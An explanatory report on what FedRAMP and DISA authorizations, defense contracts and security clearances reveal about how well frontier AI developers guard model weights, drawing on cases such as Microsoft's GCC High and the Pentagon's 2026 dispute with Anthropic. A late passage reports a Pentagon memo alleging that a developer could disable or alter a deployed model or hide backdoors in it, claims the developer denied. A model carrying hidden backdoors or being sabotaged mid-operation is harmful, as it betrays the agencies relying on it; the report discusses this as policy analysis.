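| Resource | Does it handle federal customer data? | Could a compromise affect that data? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
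| Serving cluster (machines that answer agencies' requests) | Yes | Yes | In scope |
| Laptop of an administrator of that cluster | Perhaps not | Yes, if a thief could use it to log in | In scope |
| Training cluster | Not if the developer keeps agency data out of training | Yes, if tampered weights reached the service | Arguable |
| Stored weights from which the service loads its model | No | Yes through tampering, no through copying | Probably in scope |
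| Research or backup copy that never reaches the service | No | No | Out of scope |

The serving cluster clearly falls within the scope of a FedRAMP authorization because it receives agencies' prompts and files. Controls on who can log in give the model weights on the cluster some protection, as they do for an API covered by a SOC 2 audit, but they do not necessarily stop an authorized engineer from copying the weights.

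An administrator's laptop may never hold an agency's files, but a thief could use it to log in to the serving cluster and reach many of them. The people who use the laptop are probably in scope too. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), an earlier draft of the rule, defines "information resources" to include personnel, policies and code as well as equipment. A researcher's laptop that can reach the weights but not the government service would probably be out of scope.

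Whether to include the training cluster depends on how likely tampering is. OpenAI says that it does not train on data from its government service, and Anthropic says the same of its own service by default, so neither company's training cluster should normally handle agency data. But an attacker who altered a model during training could still make it give agencies false answers or leak their files. A provider might consider this likely enough to include the cluster, or might argue that its tests of the finished model would catch any tampering.

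The difference between the government's interests and those of someone worried about theft is clearest for stored weights. Agencies may suffer if an attacker changes the file from which the government service loads its model, but merely copying the file leaves agency data unchanged. An assessor applying the rule therefore has good reason to test whether outsiders can alter the weights, and much less reason to test whether an employee can take a copy home. Some safeguards, such as a short list of people with access, help against both tampering and copying. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store, one of RAND's measures for SL4, protects only against copying.

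A model that a developer has fine-tuned on an agency's records would be an exception. Its weights might reveal some of those records, so there would be a strong case for treating the weights as federal customer data. FedRAMP's criteria for priority AI services require information from such training to stay in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.

A developer may describe its research environment in a supplement to its package, but FedRAMP will not certify anything in the supplement. The 2026 rule becomes mandatory for existing certifications only in 2027, so it did not govern OpenAI's authorization, which dates from the pilot. But the pilot's indicators required providers to apply an earlier version of the rule, and the April 2025 draft has almost the same test as the 2026 rule.

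### The developers' own authorizations

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform. FedRAMP's Marketplace entry shows the service as certified as of January 9, 2026, and neither the announcement nor the entry explains the gap. The entry describes the authorization as a "20x Pilot" on the Program path, in Class C, and shows one agency letter authorizing the service's operation or use. Pilot status doesn't establish that OpenAI met every indicator in full, though it may have.

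The authorization covers separate government versions of the two products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, agencies have to send API requests to a dedicated government address, some features are missing, and OpenAI applies additional access restrictions. The authorization is therefore weak evidence about how well OpenAI protects commercial customers' data. But the government version runs the same flagship models as the commercial API, so FedRAMP's requirements help protect at least one copy of OpenAI's most valuable weights. A thief could still look for a copy in the systems that serve commercial customers.

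Anthropic's Claude for Government has a FedRAMP High authorization, but Anthropic does not hold it directly. *Get started with Claude for Government* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the authorization is held through the Palantir Federal Cloud Service and that Schellman carried out the assessment. The product runs on a partner's infrastructure, separate from Anthropic's commercial customers. It became generally available on September 30, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*.

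The High authorization shows that Claude for Government, in its hosted environment, met a longer list of requirements than OpenAI's Moderate authorization involved, but it does not show that Anthropic is more secure than OpenAI. Some of the safeguards are probably Palantir's. Anthropic operates others. *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) says that sensitive operations on Anthropic's side need approval from two people. This is a useful safeguard against insiders, but the announcement does not specify whether copying weights counts as a sensitive operation, or whether the rule applies outside the government product.

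FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and Anthropic explains in its public-sector FAQ that its models are software components that run inside authorized environments. In the July 2026 version, the company also confirmed that Claude Enterprise, its main product for businesses, was not FedRAMP authorized. The statement "Claude is FedRAMP High" is therefore true only of particular services through which agencies can use Claude, including Amazon's and Google's government clouds and a separate Anthropic product.

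An authorization also doesn't mean the government wants to buy the product. In February 2026, the Trump administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. In April, Anthropic still described Claude for Government as authorized at FedRAMP High.

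Google offers its models on its own cloud. Its AI platform, Vertex AI, has a FedRAMP High environment, where agencies can also run Claude. The platform's authorization does not necessarily cover every Gemini product, so a buyer would need to check each product's entry in the FedRAMP Marketplace.

xAI was still seeking its first authorization in April 2026. FedScoop reported that the company was pursuing High for its Grok models, with the Department of Agriculture as sponsor. Agencies had been able to buy Grok well before that. In September 2025, GSA (2025) agreed a price of $0.42 per agency for 18 months, and the agreement offered an upgrade path to a FedRAMP version. The deal shows that a federal contract and a FedRAMP authorization are separate credentials, and that a developer can have the contract first.

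### How Microsoft's GCC High got its authorization

FedRAMP's most thoroughly documented difficult case is Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of the company's office software for sensitive government data that includes email and the Teams meeting service. In March 2026 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of FedRAMP's review of the product, based on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

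The Justice Department sponsored GCC High and authorized it in early 2020, after an assessment by a firm that Microsoft had hired. The product reached FedRAMP's own reviewers that April. They asked for data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where software encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft objected that this was too difficult for the whole suite, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. After several months, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that lacked the detail the reviewers wanted. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams.

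Two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share concerns they did not want to raise with clients or put in official reports. This exposed some problems, but it also shows how much FedRAMP doubted that assessors would criticize the companies paying them.

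In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review, which meant Microsoft would have to start again. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, his staff still did not have the diagrams. A Chinese intrusion into a related Microsoft service that summer had made FedRAMP more determined not to give in. But at a meeting in December, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft. Her department already used GCC High and could not easily have given it up.

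A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team reviewed only two services, email and Teams. It found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, noting in its summary of the decision that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. The authorization came with conditions for further oversight and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

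Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and fixed problems where possible. Its representative, John Bergin, said that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. The company said it had never received the 2024 team's criticism. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said that Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said that it had since strengthened FedRAMP's governance. It also said that auditors who meet professional standards have no inherent conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them.

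Most of the former reviewers spoke anonymously, and they had their own work to defend. Missing diagrams also don't prove that Microsoft left any data unencrypted. But Microsoft acknowledges the long dispute, and the 2024 decision does not depend on which side was right about the diagrams. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP authorized GCC High largely because agencies already depended on it. A less secure product with as many users might have been authorized too, so this authorization is very weak evidence that GCC High is secure.

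ProPublica describes the decision as highly unusual, and it would be unfair to assume that other authorizations happened the same way. The reviewers also withheld approval for more than three years, longer than a paying client would tolerate from a private auditor. The risk with AI products is that agencies might come to depend on them before a review is finished. Deals such as xAI's make early adoption almost free, but no public evidence shows that adoption has influenced FedRAMP's decision on any frontier developer.

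GSA also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. A 2024 White House memorandum had described a more ambitious program, with experts who could check providers' claims. The narrower view already appeared in the draft scope rule of April 2025, which described an authorization as confirming that a provider had completed an assessment and left agencies to decide whether to use the service. By early 2026 FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while it was issuing authorizations at a record pace. Former staff called it little more than a rubber stamp, which GSA disputes.

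In GSA's view, an authorization means that an agency will find an adequate file of evidence about the product. Agencies can read that file and then reject the product. Journalists and legislators usually see only the Marketplace entry, so they can't tell whether the file describes strong security or begins with a warning, as GCC High's does.

### What authorization costs and what it implies about spending

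Authorization is expensive, so a reader might take it as a sign that a company invests heavily in security. GAO asked 13 providers what they had spent on authorizations between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million, with a total of about $12.4 million and an average of roughly $1.6 million.

The providers counted different costs. All eight included the assessor's fee, but four left out their own labor and contractors, and only three included the cost of upgrading their systems. One provider's figure of about $367,000 was for the assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million, which also covered labor and upgrades. The figures therefore mix spending on better security with spending on demonstrating it. They also predate 20x, which may be cheaper.

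Spending $3 million is a serious commitment for a small company but a minor one for a frontier developer. Even the highest figure, $3.7 million, is less than 5% of the training cost that RAND cites for GPT-4, and it is an even smaller share of revenue. MeriTalk reports that in October 2026 Anthropic estimated that a 40% discount for government customers could save them $1 billion. If the whole saving came from the discount, those customers would still pay Anthropic $1.5 billion, and $3.7 million is about 0.25% of that. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, and MeriTalk's report does not give the period the estimate covers. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, authorization would cost about 2.5% of the revenue from this one group of customers.

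A developer could therefore pay for authorization out of its sales budget without spending much on protecting its weights. The 20x indicators don't prevent this. One requires a provider to keep reviewing whether its security investments are effective, but it sets no minimum for that spending. An attacker that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop can spend nearly three times as much on a single operation as the highest authorization cost reported to GAO.

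A start-up may lack FedRAMP authorization because it cannot afford it, but a frontier developer easily can. A frontier developer without authorization more likely has not tried to sell its own cloud product to federal agencies, reaches them through another company's cloud, is still under review, or has a product that does not yet meet the requirements. Only the last of these reasons reflects badly on its security.

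## AI models on government clouds and classified networks

A developer's model can reach military users through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's government cloud, even if the developer has no military security authorization of its own. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, mostly assesses the cloud's security. If the model runs on Amazon's cloud, a claim that it is "cleared for IL5" may therefore be better evidence of Amazon's security than of the developer's.

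### Impact levels and who grants them

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) evaluates cloud services for the department against the requirements in its Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. The guide has four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

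IL2 covers public information and other unclassified data that needs little protection. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records, which law or policy restricts even though it isn't secret. IL5 adds unclassified information from national security systems, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. IL6 covers information classified up to secret. The Defense Department also refers to IL7 networks, which hold highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists control baselines in the guide only for levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, so outsiders can't look up IL7's requirements there.

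DISA grants a provisional authorization to cloud services that meet the requirements. This allows the provider to host the department's work, as Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview* explains, but it doesn't approve any particular use. Each agency still has to authorize its own system, as under FedRAMP, but it can rely on DISA's review of the cloud and concentrate on what it has added.

DISA's reviews also build on FedRAMP. The department used to accept FedRAMP assessments only toward IL2, but a later edition of the guide extended this to IL4, IL5 and IL6, according to Schellman. A cloud's FedRAMP High and IL5 authorizations are therefore probably not independent evidence of its security.

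An authorization applies to particular products in a particular configuration. Google's cloud platform has IL5, while Google Workspace, its email and document suite, has IL4. Customers who want either level have to use a Google product that enforces the required settings, and pay for a higher tier of support. An agency that didn't do this could use Google's cloud without being covered by its authorization.

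Impact levels depend on the data that goes into a system, but an AI model can produce something more sensitive than that data. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a warning about this from Garrett Lee, a vice president at the technology company Broadcom. In his hypothetical example, an AI system combines maintenance, supply and deployment records to assess which military units are vulnerable, which no single record showed. DISA's authorization of the cloud can't determine whether an agency should allow an AI system to combine records this way.

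### Whose controls protect a hosted model

A table that OpenAI publishes for government customers shows how the host affects a product's authorization level. In November 2026, the versions of ChatGPT and the API that OpenAI runs itself reached only FedRAMP Moderate. The API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, reached FedRAMP High and IL5 when agencies used them through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers. OpenAI supplies the models in both cases, so the higher levels come mainly from Amazon's cloud. Agencies can also host ChatGPT Gov themselves on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. The table lists no level for ChatGPT Gov, probably because the level depends on the cloud and on how each agency sets it up.

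A hosted model inherits many of its security controls from the cloud it runs on. For example, an assessor examines the locks, guards and visitor records at Amazon's data centers once, and every service that runs there can count those safeguards as its own. DISA's *Best Practices Guide for DoD Cloud Mission Owners* (2015) divides the security risk between the cloud provider and the agency, depending on the type of service. A hosted AI model adds a third party, its developer, and the following table shows a simplified division of duties among the three.

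| Party | Duties for the government copy | Other copies it has to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Host, such as Amazon | Guards the data centers, separates government customers from others, vets maintenance staff | Any copies on its commercial cloud |
| Developer, such as Anthropic | Trains the model and supplies updates | Research, backup and commercial copies on its own systems |
| Agency | Chooses the data and users, configures the service, accepts the remaining risk | None |

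Google both trains Gemini and runs the cloud that hosts it, so an authorization for Gemini on Google's cloud is better evidence about Google's security than Claude's presence on Amazon's cloud is about Anthropic's. Even so, the people who run Google's government cloud may have little to do with the clusters where its researchers train the next model.

A dispute with the Pentagon led Anthropic to describe its role in unusual detail. In March 2026 the government argued that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by disabling Claude or sending it harmful updates. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Ramasamy denied this on Anthropic's behalf. He wrote that the company's staff can't log in to the Pentagon's systems or see what military users type into Claude, and that Anthropic can provide updates only if the government and the cloud provider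 approve them. In a later court filing, reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account. However, the government eventually dropped its claim that the company could manipulate a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal appeals court still ruled for the government, partly because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

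If Ramasamy's account is right, a dishonest Anthropic engineer can't copy the weights from the Pentagon's systems, but Anthropic's security team also can't watch for theft there and has to rely on the host and the government to notice it.

### Deployments on GenAI.mil and classified networks

GenAI.mil, the War Department's AI platform for unclassified work, opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. The War Department (2025) announced that all tools on the platform were certified for controlled unclassified information and IL5. On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, which it describes as accredited at the same level, and xAI's Grok, under the brand Starshield AI. By then the platform had more than 1.7 million users, according to MeriTalk.

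Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute over Anthropic's contract restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons ended the plan.

Anthropic says Claude was on classified networks before any of its rivals, and Defense One (2026) reported that it was still the only frontier model there in February 2026. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and turned to other suppliers. Noury (2026) reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that the Pentagon announced agreements on May 1 with seven companies to put their technology on IL6 and IL7 networks. The War Department's release now lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

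| Model | Where it runs | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil | IL5 | Live since December 9, 2025 |
| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil | IL5 | Live since August 31, 2026 |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil | IL5 | Live since August 31, 2026 |
| OpenAI's API and Codex | AWS GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL5 | On offer in November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Gov | Azure OpenAI, hosted by the agency | None listed by OpenAI | On offer in November 2026 |
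| Claude | Amazon's and Google's government clouds | FedRAMP High | Open to civilian agencies |
| Claude | Classified military networks | Classified | About 90% replaced by September 10, 2026 |
| Technology from eight companies | Classified military networks | IL6 and IL7 | Agreed in May 2026; ChatGPT and Grok apparently in use by September |

The agreements of May 2026 were promises to deploy, and the announcement didn't show that any model was already running. Better evidence came in September, when the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, spoke to reporters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, including everything on Maven, a military system that the software company Palantir supplies. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT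 and found Grok much faster.

Michael expected to finish the move by the end of September. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a federal supply chain law, although a California court had struck down a separate designation in August. Anthropic challenged the appeals court's ruling, and the exclusion still stood in mid-November. It applies to Defense Department contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude.

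### What a deployment is evidence of

A government deployment shows that a copy of the model can run inside an accredited enclave, a closed-off group of systems with restricted access. It also shows that an official has accepted the remaining risk to the government's data. That official can see test results and security plans that outsiders can't, so the decision is some evidence about the enclave's security.

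Classified networks may protect model weights very well. They are separate from the public internet, so a criminal group can't attack one the way it would attack a company's website. RAND recommends similar isolation at SL5 for weights that are not in production use. A copy on a classified network could therefore be harder to steal than any copy the developer keeps, though spies have more reason to attack a network that holds military secrets.

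But the Pentagon's choice of models seems to have had little to do with how well developers guard their weights. A defense official told Defense One that a key reason Claude came first was that it was the easiest to deploy on clouds powered by AWS, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud program. Michael said the Pentagon moved to using several suppliers because of the danger of depending on a single model that might fall behind. These are sensible reasons for a buyer, but they could apply equally well to a developer with poor internal security.

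The list of eight companies is stronger evidence that weight security was not a condition. Nvidia's agreement centers on its open Nemotron models, whose weights outsiders can download, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public. Reflection, another company on the list, plans to build open models but had not released any when it signed. If the Pentagon puts models with public weights on its most sensitive networks, a place on those networks isn't by itself evidence that a developer keeps its weights secret.

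Losing a deployment can be equally uninformative about security. The Pentagon removed Claude after a disagreement about contract terms, and the appeals court was concerned that Anthropic might influence how the model behaves. Neither the dispute nor the ruling is evidence that Claude's weights are easier to steal than those of the models that replaced it.

### Why the other copies still matter

A developer whose model runs on a government cloud usually has other copies elsewhere that are less well protected. The following example uses invented probabilities to show how much a well-protected government deployment can help.

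Suppose there are five copies of a model's weights. Two are on government clouds, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each of them in a given year. The other three are on the developer's own systems, with a 5% chance each. If the risks are independent, the probability that a thief steals at least one copy is one minus the probability that all five stay safe:

1 − 0.99² × 0.95³ ≈ 16%

If the government copies were perfectly secure, the probability would still be:

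1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

| Change to the five copies | Chance that a thief steals at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| Make both government copies perfectly secure | 14.3% |
| Delete one of the developer's three copies | 11.5% |
| Protect the developer's three copies as well as the government ones | 4.9% |
| Add a third government copy, also at 1% | 16.8% |

Deleting one of the developer's own copies reduces the risk by more than twice as much as perfectly securing both government copies. Adding another government copy slightly increases the total risk, even though that copy is well protected.

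Real risks are not independent, since one corrupt engineer might have access to several copies. At the extreme, the two government copies would be vulnerable only when the developer's third copy was too. The total risk would then be 5%, and perfecting the government copies would not reduce it. Whatever the overlap, those two copies can add at most two percentage points to the total, because their risks sum to 2%.

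The example could understate the value of a government deployment if the developer learns from it. Engineers who have prepared a model for an isolated network might bring stricter habits back to the research environment. But the host cloud's impact level doesn't require this, so a reader would need separate evidence that it had happened.

### Microsoft's China-based engineers

The 1% in the example is based on the assumption that few people can reach the government copies. An authorization may be poor evidence of who those people are. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain highly sensitive Defense Department computer systems.

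Only US citizens with security clearances may access the Defense Department's most sensitive data. Microsoft therefore relied on "digital escorts", cleared US citizens who supervised its foreign engineers' work. According to ProPublica, the company developed this arrangement to satisfy defense officials who were worried about its foreign employees, but the escorts often lacked the technical expertise to police the engineers' work. Escorts without that expertise are a weak safeguard against malicious commands. Security experts were also concerned because Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data.

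Microsoft defended the program as "tightly monitored and supplemented by layers of security mitigations". Dudley (2025) reports in *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers* that the company also pointed to Lockbox, an internal review process that checks whether a request is safe. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, said it tested candidates' technical skills and trained them. ProPublica described an opening for espionage rather than a known theft, and its reporting was about the maintenance of cloud systems in general, not AI models.

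Microsoft said that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but ProPublica reported that Pentagon officials under three presidents had not noticed it. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon in 2025, and found no mention of China-based operations or foreign engineers. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, described the plan's account of the escorts as vague. Microsoft may have explained more in conversation, but a reviewer who had only the plan would not have learned where the engineers were.

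The same gap could affect an AI developer that puts its model on another company's cloud. The developer depends on the host's choice of maintenance staff as much as on its locks and firewalls, and may know as little about those staff as the Pentagon did. They might be able to reach files on the servers they maintain, including model weights, unless encryption or other controls prevent it.

On July 18, 2025, days after the first report, Microsoft announced that it would stop using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. By September it had banned its technology vendors from using personnel based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following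 a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, its government cloud for less sensitive civilian data. It declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the defense work, or whether it would keep using escorts.

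## Defense contracts and security clearances

Before a model can run on a military network, the Pentagon has to agree to buy it, and the developer's staff need security clearances to help with classified work. A clearance is more relevant to security than a contract, because before granting one, officials look for signs that a foreign government could influence the company or its employees. But like FedRAMP's reviewers, they do this to protect the government's information, not model weights.

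### The awards of 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office sets the department's AI standards, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). It said it aimed to speed up the department's adoption of advanced AI (CDAO, 2025). MeriTalk reported that the office wanted the companies to help develop "agentic AI workflows". In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, such as searching records, comparing them and drafting a report.

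A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under an agreement, and the amount it has legally committed, or obligated, can be far less. When the Pentagon first announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it obligated just under $2 million and expected the work to finish by July 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted this short schedule with those of other large Pentagon technology contracts, which spread their announced totals over many years.

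HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of procurement records, shows that nine months later, at the end of March 2026, still only about $2.0 million had been obligated, or 1% of the announced value. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the recorded potential value had grown by one dollar. US Cyber Command had signed a separate, little-known agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. HigherGov lists it as worth $3.5 million and fully funded, so more money had been obligated under it than under the first agreement.

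The $2 million actually committed under OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon award is too small to suggest that the Pentagon examined the company thoroughly first or that the company has a lot to lose if its security fails. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $10 billion in June 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, so $2 million was about 0.02% of it. A developer would not rebuild its research environment to keep a customer of that size, though it might do so for the larger contracts that could follow.

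### What an "other transaction" requires

OpenAI's award is an "other transaction", a type of agreement Congress created to attract companies put off by the paperwork of defense contracting. Most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, does not apply to it. For example, HigherGov lists the agreement as exempt from the cost accounting standards. HigherGov also lists significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, one of the conditions under which the department may use an other transaction for a prototype.

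The department still has to hold a competition where practicable, and the laws against fraud and bribery also apply. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the developer can get a follow-on production contract without competing again.

An ordinary defense contract that involves controlled information normally contains a standard clause on protecting it, which refers to the safeguards in NIST SP 800-171. An other transaction agreement contains such requirements only if the two sides write them in. Neither the ceiling nor the legal form shows whether they did so in 2025, or whether any such requirements covered the model weights as well as the government's information.

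The contract terms that became public cover how the government may use a model and don't address its protection from theft. TechSpot reported that OpenAI said the government had to follow its usage policies, which at the time banned weapons development. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

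A defense award can come before a security authorization, as xAI's civilian deal did. xAI won its Pentagon award more than a year before Grok became available to GenAI.mil users.

### Personnel and facility clearances

A personnel clearance is the government's finding that one person may see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. An employer that does classified work must sponsor the applicant, and can do so only for a job that requires access. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and, for higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then decide whether anything the investigators found could make the person unreliable or open to pressure. After that, automated checks look for new arrests, financial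 trouble and similar warning signs.

Normally, only US citizens can hold a security clearance. Frontier developers recruit researchers from all over the world, so a developer could not get clearances for all of its research staff.

A facility clearance is a finding that a company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, it applies to a legal entity, not a building. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, usually because it wants to give the company classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines who owns and runs the company. The company's most senior leaders and the employees in charge of its security and insider-threat programs need personnel clearances.

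DCSA also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company has to disclose foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. A foreign investor doesn't automatically disqualify the company, but DCSA can require measures to limit that investor's influence. These range from a board resolution barring the investor from classified information to, in the strictest cases, having cleared US citizens exercise the investor's voting rights.

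A subsidiary can hold a clearance of its own. Its parent company must then either be cleared too or be formally excluded from the subsidiary's classified information, so it is worth checking which company is the holder. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for instance, is with OpenAI Public Sector LLC.

| Approval | What it allows | What officials examine | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel clearance | One person may see the secrets that their job requires | Personal history, finances, foreign ties | Colleagues who have no clearance |
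| Facility clearance | A company may take on classified work | Owners, foreign influence, senior leaders, procedures for classified information | Systems that hold only the company's own data |
| Approval of a room or computer system | Staff may keep or discuss secrets there | Construction, locks, alarms, separation from other networks | The company's other offices and clusters |

### What cleared staff are evidence of

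Anthropic holds a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted after an 18-month vetting process, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026, it said cleared employees would stay involved in the deployment. These facts don't show how many of the people with access to the companies' research systems have clearances.

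Clearing a small group does little to prevent insider theft if many other people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 employees can reach a developer's weights and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 9.5%. If 50 of these employees obtain clearances and the vetting eliminates their risk entirely, the chance falls to 9.1%. Cutting the number of people with access to 200, without vetting any of them, would reduce it to 2%.

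Clearing 50 employees could still help protect the other 950. DCSA's work is specifically about foreign intelligence services, the attackers that RAND's higher security levels are meant to stop. Private auditors mostly check ordinary procedures, and FedRAMP assessors protect agency data against many kinds of failure. A company with a facility clearance has to run an insider-threat program for its cleared staff, train them to recognize suspicious approaches, and report any that occur. A security team that does this for 50 people could extend some of it to the rest of the company.

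Clearances also let the government warn a developer about threats it can't discuss publicly. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from a secret source that a foreign service is trying to recruit researchers at a particular laboratory. If nobody at the laboratory has a clearance, the agency may have to send a vague warning or none at all. A head of security with a clearance can hear the details and change who has access to the weights. How much this helps depends on whether the agency chooses to share what it knows and whether she can act on it without explaining why to uncleared colleagues.

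A facility clearance is moderate evidence that a developer's leaders have passed government vetting, that the government knows about its foreign investors and that the company has some experience of counterintelligence. It is weak evidence that the developer's research cluster is well protected, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency doesn't have to inspect a cluster that holds the company's own unclassified work.

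### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The contract dispute that led to Claude's removal from military networks began after Anthropic had passed several government reviews. By the summer of 2025, the company had its facility clearance, authorization for Claude at FedRAMP High and at impact levels 4 and 5, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

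According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implies that the company is essential, even though the first implies that it is a danger to national security. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain risk designation the same day and signed it on March 3.

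Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's insistence on its restrictions, its increasingly hostile statements to the press, and a remark by an Anthropic executive questioning how the military had used Claude in an operation.

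Anthropic denied that it could access a deployed model. It said its usage restrictions were purely contractual because it had no technical means of enforcing them. It also told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation the executive had asked about.

Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation under the first law was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk before the dispute. The file included a contractor's background report on Anthropic, but the report contained no evidence of the risks Michael described. The department's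 rules call for its under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead. One day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about a new contract.

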